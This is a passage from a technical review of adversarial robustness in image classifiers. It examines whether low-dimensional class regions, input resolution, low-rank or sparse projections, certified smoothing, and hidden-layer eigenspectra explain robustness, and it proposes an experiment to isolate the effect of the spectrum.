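Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, using the leaderboard's robust accuracies at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The participation ratio, averaged over classes, fell as robust accuracy rose, from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones.

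It also varied widely between classes. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, it ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the sampled images were unrecognisable. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, it was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and some samples from these classes looked like the animals. The nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension that Leavitt and Morcos used also fell as robustness increased.

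ImageNet networks followed the same trend. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs of a class. The starting noise was also farther from the regions of the more robust networks, as expected from the geometric argument.

The very high values for ordinary networks are due in large part to the sampling method. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its true participation ratio equals the number of input dimensions, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. A finite sample gives a lower value. A million noise images would give about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size, almost exactly the values for the ordinary networks. These networks become confident after such small changes to the starting noise that the samples are still essentially noise.

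An experiment with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, is consistent with this explanation. Salvatore and colleagues found participation ratios above 135,000 for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", and could not statistically distinguish them from the ratio for a string of random letters.

The finding that ordinary networks confidently classify images very close to noise is still informative. But the participation ratio and the distance to the region are not independent evidence for the theory, because both depend on how far the procedure has to move the noise.

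The threshold of 0.9 also affects robust and ordinary networks differently. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust networks typically assign a probability of only 60% to 70% to test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often assign at least 95%. Many real photographs of cats must therefore lie outside a robust network's region for cats. Multiplying the class scores by a constant greater than 1 would enlarge this region without changing any decision, so part of the trend could reflect confidence.

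Salvatore and colleagues suggest that a network cannot become robust unless its regions have as few dimensions as human categories. Their data support a correlation but not this requirement, which fails in a simple case. The earlier classifier that sums 100 coordinates has the largest possible ℓ2 margin, yet each of its two class regions is half of the input space. Without the limits on colour values, the sampling procedure would give a participation ratio of at least 99 out of 100.

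The dimension of a region is also a poor guide to the dimension of a representation, because the wave code described earlier turns a one-dimensional range of angles into a high-dimensional representation. These smaller regions are therefore consistent with the finding that one robust ResNet-18 had a higher-dimensional representation in its penultimate layer than an ordinary one.

### Image resolution

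An older argument blames the number of pixels. In a high-dimensional cube, almost every point lies close to the edge of any region that fills less than half of the volume, a phenomenon called concentration of measure. Shafahi and colleagues used it to prove that, for an image the classifier gets right, an adversarial perturbation exists with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi n\gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}.$$

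Here n is the number of colour values, γ is the mean squared change per value, and U is the class's highest density in the cube. If U stays bounded as n grows, the probability approaches 1 for any γ, however small.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that U does not stay bounded for real images. They enclosed the images of each class in a box aligned with the principal components and estimated the box's volume as e^(−λn). To get enough images for this estimate, they had to create dozens of altered copies of each original. The average λ on their three datasets was between 0.80 and 1.28 for images of 32 × 32 pixels, and between 2.27 and 2.91 for 96 × 96 pixels. Confining a class to this volume makes U at least e^(λn), which grows with n much faster than e^(−πnγ) shrinks, because πγ is only about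 0.0003 for a typical γ of 10⁻⁴. The probability guaranteed by the theorem is then below zero, so the theorem implies nothing about these images.

They therefore tested the effect of resolution directly. The three datasets contained photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and synthetic images whose class was the program that generated them. They reduced the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side and trained separate networks at each size, using four architectures and four training or defence methods, for a total of 192 networks. They then used a version of PGD to search for the smallest perturbation that fooled a network on each image.

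The table shows the perturbation needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Each ℓ2 length is the square root of the product of the mean squared change and the number of colour values.

| Dataset | Mean squared change at 64 pixels | At 400 pixels | ℓ2 length at 64 pixels | At 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 667 millionths | 43 millionths | 2.9 | 4.6 |
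| Food | 315 millionths | 57 millionths | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Synthetic images | 71 millionths | 3.3 millionths | 0.93 | 1.25 |

At high resolution, the mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 to 22, so attackers could make much fainter changes, but the total ℓ2 length of the perturbation increased. Whether the high-resolution networks were less robust therefore depends on how one measures the perturbation.

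Enlarging an image from 64 to 400 pixels by repeating each pixel would leave the mean squared change of a given perturbation the same and multiply its ℓ2 length by 6.25. In the experiment, the length grew by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.6, so the larger images gave attackers an advantage that enlargement alone does not explain.

The experiment did not measure the dimension of any representation, but one of the architectures helps to separate the effect of image resolution from that of representation dimension. It used a frozen CLIP encoder that resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so its layers had the same number of units at every resolution. On the food images, a successful attack on the undefended version still required a mean squared change 6.5 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64. Resolution can also affect the eigenspectrum, since Kong and colleagues found flatter spectra for larger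 images. An experiment that varied only resolution could therefore find both higher-dimensional representations and vulnerability to smaller perturbations without showing that one caused the other.

### Low-rank and projected inputs

Another group of experiments keeps the number of pixels the same but removes detail. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* treats each colour channel of an image as a matrix and keeps only its k largest singular values, which usually blurs the image. It trained ResNet-50 networks on these low-rank images and tested them on unmodified ones. The attack was 20 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, aimed at a chosen wrong class.

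| Dataset | Rank of training images | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Full | 95.87% | 78.35% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 81.81% | 73.99% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 73.99% | 70.16% |
| ImageNet | 30 | 73.19% | 69.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | Full | 99.93% | 95.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.43% | 94.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 99.27% | 91.54% |

Lower rank improved robustness on ImageNet but reduced ordinary accuracy there by up to 9 points. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference. The ImageNet gain is smaller than it looks, because an attack that fails to produce the attacker's chosen class may still produce another wrong answer. Adversarial training worked better than lowering the rank. In a separate test, adversarially trained networks classified low-rank images much more accurately than ordinary networks did, by more than 20 percentage points at some ranks. This suggests that adversarially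 trained networks rely less on fine detail.

The rank of each image also does not indicate how many directions a dataset fills. For example, a dataset could consist of 32 × 32 images of the form uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of 32 independent random values, each 1 or −1. Every image has the lowest possible rank, 1, but the dataset's participation ratio is 1,024, the maximum, because no two pixels are correlated across the dataset.

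#### Certified guarantees

Projecting every image onto the same low-dimensional subspace does limit the dimension of the dataset. Awasthi and colleagues combined this with randomized smoothing, in which a network classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common answers have probabilities p_A and p_B, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

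$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice, the probabilities are estimates, so the guarantee holds with high probability. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the image harder to classify.

The projection eases this trade-off because it removes most of the noise and little of the image. Noise in n dimensions has a length of about σ√n, but only about σ√d remains after projection onto d dimensions. Training can therefore use a σ up to √(n/d) times as large for the same disturbance. Awasthi and colleagues kept 200 of the 1,024 components in each colour channel, which allows a σ about 2.3 times as large. If p_A stays at 0.9 and p_B at 0.1, raising σ from 0.5 to 1.13 increases the guaranteed radius from 0.64 to 1.45.

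In their CIFAR-10 experiments, noise at about half this maximum worked well. At a radius of 1, they guaranteed correct answers on at least 35% of images with a network whose ordinary accuracy was about 65%. The same smoothing method without projection had an ordinary accuracy of only about 50% at that level. Projection made results slightly worse at very small radii because it discards some useful information. Gradient masking cannot inflate these figures because they do not depend on an attack.

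They also obtained guarantees against ℓ∞ perturbations, but only for images expressed as a sum of cosine waves. The limit is on how much the strength of each wave can change, not each pixel, so these guarantees are not comparable with those for the usual pixel limit of 8/255.

This result is the strongest evidence in favour of low-dimensional inputs. The defence works because the projection stays in place during an attack and removes any part of the perturbation outside the subspace. It doesn't constrain the network's hidden layers, whose representations could have a high or low effective dimension.

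#### Sparse projections

The number of components may matter less for robustness than how each one weights the pixels. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compared ordinary principal components with sparse ones, which have mostly zero pixel weights. On MNIST, about 5% of each sparse component's weights were nonzero. Both kinds of projection fed the same small network and used 100 to 200 components.

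Under FGSM on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, accuracy dropped below 80% with ordinary components but stayed above 95% with sparse ones. At a budget of 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse components and close to chance with ordinary ones. The gap was wider under PGD. Sparse components also did better on a task with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, though only slightly under the gradient-free Square Attack.

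Their analysis of linear classifiers explains why. If a projection W feeds a read-out with weights u, the score depends on the pixels through the weights Wᵀu. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that can change the answer is

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{m}{\|W^\top u\|_1},$$

where m is the size of the score and the denominator is the sum of the absolute pixel weights. Suppose the classifier uses one component of length 1. Spread evenly over MNIST's 784 pixels, its absolute weights add up to 28. Spread over only 39 pixels, they add up to about 6.2, so the same attack moves the score less than a quarter as far. Sparsity helps as long as it does not shrink m by as much.

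Against an ℓ2 attack, the denominator is the Euclidean length of Wᵀu, which is 1 for both components, so sparsity gives no advantage in this example. In the experiments, the two projections also performed similarly on MNIST under small ℓ2 perturbations, but the sparse one did better as the perturbations grew.

The main comparison held the number of components fixed, so it shows a benefit of sparsity, not of low dimension. Steunou and colleagues did find that using more components slightly reduced robustness. But they compared the two projections only with each other, so the experiment can't show how either would compare with a network that receives the original pixels.

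## Whether the spectrum itself can cause robustness

The third position is that robustness depends on how far apart the class scores are and how fast they change with the input, so the eigenspectrum matters only when it alters one of these. The mathematics supports this view for a finished network, because two networks can make identical predictions despite having very different spectra, and networks that share a spectrum can differ greatly in robustness. Training produces far fewer of these combinations, so a spectral penalty could still improve robustness in practice.

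### Margin and input gradient

Take an image x that a network correctly assigns to class y, and let k be another class. The score gap is g(x) = z_y(x) − z_k(x), and class k overtakes class y when the gap falls below zero. For a small perturbation δ,

$$g(x+\delta) \approx g(x) + \nabla_x g(x)\cdot\delta.$$

Among perturbations of a given Euclidean length, the one that points directly against the gradient lowers the gap most, by its length times ‖∇g‖. The smallest perturbation that changes the answer therefore has a length of about

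$$d \approx \min_{k\neq y}\frac{z_y(x)-z_k(x)}{\left\|\nabla_x z_y(x)-\nabla_x z_k(x)\right\|_2}.$$

For example, if the gap is 2 and the gradient has length 4, the distance is about 0.5. Multiplying every score by ten makes the gap and the gradient ten times larger but leaves the distance unchanged, so neither a large gap nor a small gradient is enough by itself to make the distance large.

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives this estimate and a lower bound on it. The bound is the smallest score gap divided by the product of √2 and the Frobenius norm of the scores' Jacobian, which explains why a smaller Jacobian should improve robustness if the gaps stay the same. It is consistent with the success of the gradient penalty that Nassar and colleagues used as a benchmark, and with the small Jacobians of the selective networks that Leavitt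 and Morcos trained.

For an ℓ∞ attack, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, as in the earlier analysis of sparse projections. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, derives both this distance and the FGSM direction from the same relation between norms.

The estimate is exact for a linear classifier. A network of rectified linear units is linear within each of many small regions of input space. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) describes how to find the smallest perturbation within one region. The true minimum is the smallest across all regions, but there are usually far too many to search. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) nevertheless reports that first-order predictions closely matched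 the measured effects of attacks.

The formula also shows where a hidden layer could matter. Let h be the representation in the penultimate layer, J its Jacobian, and v the difference between the read-out weights of classes y and k. Without biases, the distance for that pair of classes is

$$d \approx \frac{v\cdot h}{\left\|J^\top v\right\|_2}.$$

The covariance matrix of h does not appear in this ratio, so a change in the spectrum can alter robustness only by changing h, J or v in a way that changes the ratio, or by changing how the network behaves beyond the first-order approximation.

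### One classifier with many spectra

Suppose a hidden layer is linear, with h = Wx, and the read-out computes the scores as Uh. Multiply the activations by an invertible matrix A and the read-out by its inverse:

$$W \to AW, \qquad U \to UA^{-1}.$$

The new scores are UA⁻¹AWx = UWx, the same as before for every input. The gradients are also the same, so in exact arithmetic FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack would find the same perturbations and give the same robust accuracy. But the layer's covariance matrix changes from Σ to AΣAᵀ.

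Let the layer have two uncorrelated units with variance 1, so that Σ = diag(1, 1) and the participation ratio is 2. With A = diag(1, 0.01), the second unit's activations shrink by a factor of 100 and its read-out weights grow by the same factor. The variances become 1 and 0.0001, and the participation ratio is

$$\frac{(1+0.0001)^2}{1^2+0.0001^2} \approx 1.0002.$$

The effective dimension has fallen almost to its minimum without any change in robustness. The same method can produce any spectrum with positive eigenvalues. If Σ is invertible and Σ′ is the desired covariance matrix, A = Σ′^(1/2) Σ^(−1/2) gives the layer that covariance. An engineer could therefore give the same linear network a flat, 1/n or very steep spectrum without changing its predictions.

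Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how far this freedom extends in two-layer linear networks. They describe every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task as well as possible, and show that the hidden representations can take almost any form. In one demonstration, the representations of a task's items form the outline of an elephant. They also prove that random input noise of variance σ² raises the expected loss by σ²/2 times the squared Frobenius norm of UW, the product of the two weight matrices. Because the increase depends only on this product, the hidden layer's spectrum has no effect on this average-case robustness either.

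### One spectrum with different robustness

A network's robustness can also change while its eigenspectrum stays the same. Many MNIST pixels near the edge of the image are black in every digit. Adding large weights from these pixels to a hidden layer changes no activation on any MNIST image, so it doesn't affect the eigenspectrum. But it can make the network less robust, because an attacker who brightens those pixels can now cause large changes in the hidden layer.

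Suppose the score gap is 2 and the gradient has length 4, as before, and the added weights contribute a perpendicular component of length 400. The distance to the boundary falls from 0.5 to about 0.005, so a perturbation about a hundredth as large can now fool the network. Accuracy on unperturbed images and every measure of effective dimension are unchanged.

Braun and colleagues made this kind of change to two-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST. The networks stayed as accurate without noise but became much more sensitive to input noise. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) gives several ways to make a model easier to attack without affecting its performance on natural images, and emphasises the role of low-variance components of the data.

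### What limits this freedom in trained networks

These examples rule out a general law connecting spectrum and robustness, but a connection could still hold among trained networks, because weight decay, fixed read-outs and nonlinear activations all restrict the possible rescalings.

#### Weight decay

Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. If the weight vectors into and out of the second unit in the two-unit example each have length 1, their squared lengths add up to 2. The rescaling changes the lengths to 0.01 and 100, which raises the sum to about 10,000. A network trained with weight decay would therefore not converge to the rescaled weights.

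*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) reports that, in linear networks that reconstruct their inputs, separate penalties on the two weight matrices reduce the allowed transformations from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) describes the same two sets of transformations for deep linear networks. Rotations and reflections don't stretch the cloud of activations, so they don't change the eigenvalues.

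Braun and colleagues give an exact formula for the solutions with the smallest total squared weights. If the inputs are whitened, the formula implies that the eigenvalues of the hidden layer equal the singular values of the input–output matrix. A two-unit network whose input–output matrix has singular values 3 and 1 must then have a participation ratio of 4² / (3² + 1²), or 1.6. Without the requirement that the total squared weights be as small as possible, the ratio could be anything from just above 1 up to 2.

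In this special case, changing the hidden spectrum requires changing the function the network computes, which can change the network's robustness. The spectrum may therefore correlate with robustness in networks trained with similar weight decay. Many of the deeper networks in the 1/n experiments had no weight decay, so this restriction did not apply to them.

#### Fixed read-outs

A fixed read-out cannot compensate for a rescaling of the activations. For example, Jiang and colleagues gave each layer of their networks a fixed random read-out, so a layer could not shrink a useful direction without losing part of its score. A newly trained read-out can compensate, but a penalty on its weights discourages the large weights needed to recover a direction that has shrunk a hundredfold.

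Even with a fixed read-out, most directions in a wide layer have no effect on the decision. With ten classes, at most nine directions affect the differences between scores, so a layer of 512 units has at least 503 directions that cannot change the answer. Adding units with no outgoing weights can also change the spectrum without affecting any decision. For example, if a layer has nine eigenvalues of 1 and a participation ratio of 9, adding 1,000 such units, independent and with variance 0.1, raises the ratio to about 625. Weight decay would discourage this too, by shrinking the weights into the unused units.

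#### Nonlinear activations

A rescaling passes through a nonlinear layer only if applying its matrix before the activation function is equivalent to applying some matrix after it. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) calculates which matrices meet this condition.

| Activation function | Matrices that pass through it | Can the spectrum change? |
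|---|---|---|
| None (linear layer) | Any invertible matrix | Yes, to any spectrum with positive eigenvalues |
| Rectified linear | Reordering of units and positive rescaling of each | Yes, within limits |
| Sigmoid | Reordering of units | No |

The matrix diag(1, 0.01) only rescales units by positive factors, so the earlier counterexample also works for two uncorrelated rectified linear units. But rescaling cannot remove correlations between units. If two units have a correlation of 0.9, rescaling them can lower their participation ratio towards 1 but cannot raise it above about 1.1, well short of the maximum of 2.

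Godfrey and colleagues compared permitted transformations with random rotations on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They transformed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy after a permitted transformation than after a random rotation, so later layers of a real network can't easily undo an arbitrary change of directions.

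In another experiment on MNIST, Braun and colleagues altered a network of 1,024 rectified linear units until its activations for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted classes stayed the same for the entire training set, but the function may still have changed, since the decision boundaries could have moved closer to the images. Changes such as rescaling or duplicating units preserved the function exactly, and therefore its response to any attack.

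### Whitening as the reverse case

Rescaling can also raise the effective dimension. Suppose a layer receives two inputs with variances of 1 and 0.0001, so the participation ratio is about 1.0002. Whitening multiplies the second input by 100, which makes the variances equal and raises the ratio to 2. The layer is now 100 times more sensitive to changes in the second input.

The effect on robustness depends on the read-out. If the read-out divides the weight on the second activation by 100, the classifier is unchanged. Suppose instead that the read-out always adds the two activations, and consider an input at (1, 0.01).

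| Layer | Activations | Score | Length of the gradient | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before whitening | (1, 0.01) | 1.01 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| After whitening | (1, 1) | 2 | 100 | 0.02 |

The score nearly doubles, but the gradient becomes about 71 times as long, so the distance to the boundary shrinks to about 1/36 of what it was. Something similar may have happened in the whitened network of Nassar and colleagues.

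*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) made the spectrum of the input data steeper. It rotated MNIST images onto their principal components and multiplied each component by λ^(c/2), where λ is the component's variance, so the new variance is λ^(1+c). Setting c to −1 would whiten the data, while a positive c makes the spectrum steeper. With c = 2, variances of 1 and 0.1 become 1 and 0.001. This "anti-whitening" lowered the success rate of a one-step gradient attack of size 1.0 on a small fully connected network from 41.42% to 17.06%. Accuracy on unperturbed digits fell only slightly, from 97.47% to 97.32%.

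Anti-whitening does not restrict the functions that a network can represent, because the first layer could undo it exactly. The improvement must therefore come from its effect on training. The network needs very large weights to use a low-variance component after anti-whitening, and training may never produce them. A spectrum could plausibly influence robustness in this way, but a one-step attack on MNIST is weak evidence of how much it helps.

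### Linear classifiers on power-law data

For linear classifiers, the effect of the spectrum on robustness can be calculated exactly. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) assumes that the true class depends on a score w\*·x, while the classifier uses its own weights w. An attack is called consistent if it changes the classifier's answer but not the true score. A consistent attack must be perpendicular to w\*, so it can exploit only w⊥, the part of w perpendicular to w\*.

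An ℓ2 attack of size ε can lower the classifier's score by at most ε‖w⊥‖, so it succeeds when this exceeds |w·x|. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the share of inputs for which a consistent attack exists is

$$P = 2F\left(\frac{\varepsilon\,\|w_\perp\|_2}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma\,w}}\right)-1,$$

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The numerator measures how much the attacker can move the score, and the denominator is the typical size of the score. This is the gradient-and-margin condition again, averaged over inputs. The spectrum enters only through the denominator.

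Vilucchio and colleagues then give the inputs a power-law spectrum with exponent β and a fixed total variance. They place the true weights along the direction with the most variance and fix their correlation with the classifier's weights at 0.5. The rest of the classifier's weight, which is its error, lies either in the next ten directions or in all the later ones. The table gives the results of their formula for inputs with 100 dimensions and ε = 1.

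| Exponent β | Attack exists, error in the next ten directions | Attack exists, error in the later directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| 1 | 24.4% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 16.2% | 17.5% |

A steeper spectrum lowers the risk because it moves variance into the first direction, where the classifier agrees with the true rule. This makes typical scores larger without changing the attacker's influence. Error in the later directions is more dangerous because those directions add just as much to the gradient but very little to the typical score.

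The benefit depends on the true rule following the direction with the most variance. If the true rule follows the direction with the least variance, and the classifier's error lies in other low-variance directions, the same formula gives about 83% for β = 1, and a steeper spectrum makes attacks more common than a flat one does. The protection therefore comes from variance in the directions that the classifier uses correctly, not from a low effective dimension as such.

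The result may not apply directly to neural networks, because Σ describes the inputs and not a learned representation. One could treat a network's penultimate-layer activations as the inputs, but ε would then limit the change in the activations instead of the pixels. The calculation also holds the classifier's correlation with the true rule fixed, although training on data with a different spectrum could change it. Vilucchio and colleagues derive results for trained classifiers, but they assume equal variance in every direction, so their results do not show how the spectrum affects this correlation.

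### Limiting sensitivity without setting a spectrum

If robustness depends on the gradient, a more direct defence is to limit how strongly the representation responds to the input. *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* develops such a method for cases where engineers train a representation first and add a read-out later. It starts from a lower bound on the adversarial distance, which is the ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation that changes a correct answer:

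$$d \ge \frac{v\cdot h(x)}{\|v\|_2}\cdot\frac{1}{\max_{\|x'-x\|\le R}\|J(x')\|_2}.$$

The bound applies to perturbations no longer than R. Its first factor is the distance from the representation to the read-out's decision boundary. The maximum in the second factor is the most the network can stretch a small perturbation anywhere within R of the image. If the representation is 3 units from the boundary and the network stretches perturbations by a factor of at most 6, the attacker must change the input by at least 0.5.

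Searching for the largest stretch during training is expensive. For activation functions whose slope never exceeds 1, the stretch is at most the product of the largest singular values of the weight matrices. The method penalises a simpler sum:

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\sigma_{\max}^2\left(W^{(l)}\right),$$

where γ sets the strength, L is the number of layers and σ_max is the largest singular value. The sum leaves out the read-out, which is layer L. In most of the experiments, the penalty applied only during the last 10% to 33% of training.

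The table compares the penalised networks with networks trained without a spectral penalty.

| Network and task | Test accuracy | Average adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, MNIST | Slightly lower | Larger |
| Same network with a new read-out | No loss | Larger |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Higher | Larger |
| ResNet-18 trained without labels, CIFAR-10 | Slightly higher | Slightly larger |
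| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | About 96% in both cases | Substantially larger |

On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 gained robustness mainly on images that had been close to a decision boundary. In the last experiment, pretraining on ImageNet with the penalty and then fine-tuning without it worked best. Adding a penalty during fine-tuning typically reduced robustness.

These distances come from the Tangent Attack, which uses only the predicted class. It estimates the direction of the decision boundary from random perturbations and repeatedly moves to a closer point on it. Gradient masking cannot distort its results, but a poor search can overstate the distance. The experiments do not include AutoAttack or robust accuracy at the usual budgets, so the gains are hard to compare with those of other defences.

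A network can also reduce the penalty without becoming more robust. With one hidden layer of rectified linear units and no biases, halving the hidden weights and doubling the read-out weights cuts the penalty to a quarter but leaves the function unchanged. In a toy experiment with four data points, the hidden weights also shrank and the read-out weights grew, but the decision boundary still moved farther from the data, so rescaling was not the only effect.

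These results support the view that controlling sensitivity is enough to improve robustness, without targeting a particular eigenspectrum. They do not rule out a role for the spectrum, because the penalty may also have changed it and the experiments did not measure it.

### Stable representations and robust accuracy

A small Jacobian limits how far an attack moves the representation, but that distance is not a substitute for robust accuracy. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 small fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images. Three had ordinary training, and the other 45 had adversarial training with one of three one-step attacks at one of five budgets. They measured how far each attack moved the penultimate representations, relative to the typical distance between two unperturbed images.

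The networks trained against an attack labelled ℓ∞ lost the least accuracy when tested on that same attack. Yet at the three largest budgets, their representations moved the most of any adversarially trained group, which suggests less robustness. The attacks were not equally strong, however. The ℓ∞ version divides the gradient by its largest entry, so it usually changes only a few pixels by the full ε, whereas FGSM changes nearly every pixel with a non-zero gradient by that amount. The table shows the accuracy lost at a budget of 16/255, or 1.0 for the ℓ2 attack.

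| Training | Loss under the attack used in training | Loss under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not applicable | 59.7 points |
| FGSM | 18.6 points | 18.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 22.0 points | 23.1 points |
| ℓ∞ | 8.9 points | 37.8 points |

When every network is attacked with FGSM, the ℓ∞ defence is the worst of the three on both accuracy and movement. The disagreement therefore comes mainly from testing each network on a different attack. Ismalej and colleagues recognise this, and note that they used only small networks and one-step attacks. They took their main measurements from a three-dimensional map of the activations and did not measure an eigenspectrum.

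The two measures can still conflict. In the earlier rescaling example, shrinking the second unit by a factor of 100 shrinks any movement along it by the same factor, but reduces the root-mean-square distance between images by only about 29%. The representation then looks much more stable against an attack on that unit, even though the attack succeeds exactly as often as before.

### An experiment that would isolate the spectrum

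The existing interventions change several things at once. The 1/n penalty may alter the Jacobian, the low-rank regulariser also constrains the length of the activation vectors, and Ren and colleagues changed the whole training procedure. A better test would vary the exponent α while holding the other likely causes of robustness constant:

1. Train a standard network, such as a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with target exponents from about 0.5 to 3 in one chosen layer. Include a control whose target is the exponent that the network learns without a penalty.
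2. Fix the total variance of the layer at 1. Constrain the leading eigenvalues as well as the tail, so that a larger α always comes with a lower participation ratio and a lower component count.
3. Add a Jacobian penalty and a read-out penalty, and adjust their strengths until the networks have the same average Jacobian norm and the same read-out norm. Match both the Frobenius norm and the largest singular value of the Jacobian, because an attacker exploits the largest stretch.
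4. Compare only networks with nearly equal accuracy on unperturbed images, and train each setting from at least five random starting points.
5. Measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack at the standard ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, and add an attack adapted to the penalty. Check that accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows.
6. Measure the score gap and its input gradient on the same images, to see whether they account for any remaining differences.

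The experiment should also test the networks before matching. If α changes robustness only in the unmatched networks, the spectrum probably affects robustness through the Jacobian, the read-out or ordinary accuracy. A spectral penalty could then still help train robust networks, but a direct penalty on sensitivity might be as effective with less computation.

If robustness still varies with α after matching, the measurements in step 6 become important. Networks with equal norms can still have different values of ‖Jᵀv‖, which also depends on whether the read-out relies on the directions that the network amplifies most. The spectrum might change that reliance or increase the distance between classes. An effect that remained among networks with the same ratios of score gap to gradient would be the strongest evidence against the third position, since it would have to come from behaviour that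 the first-order approximation doesn't capture.
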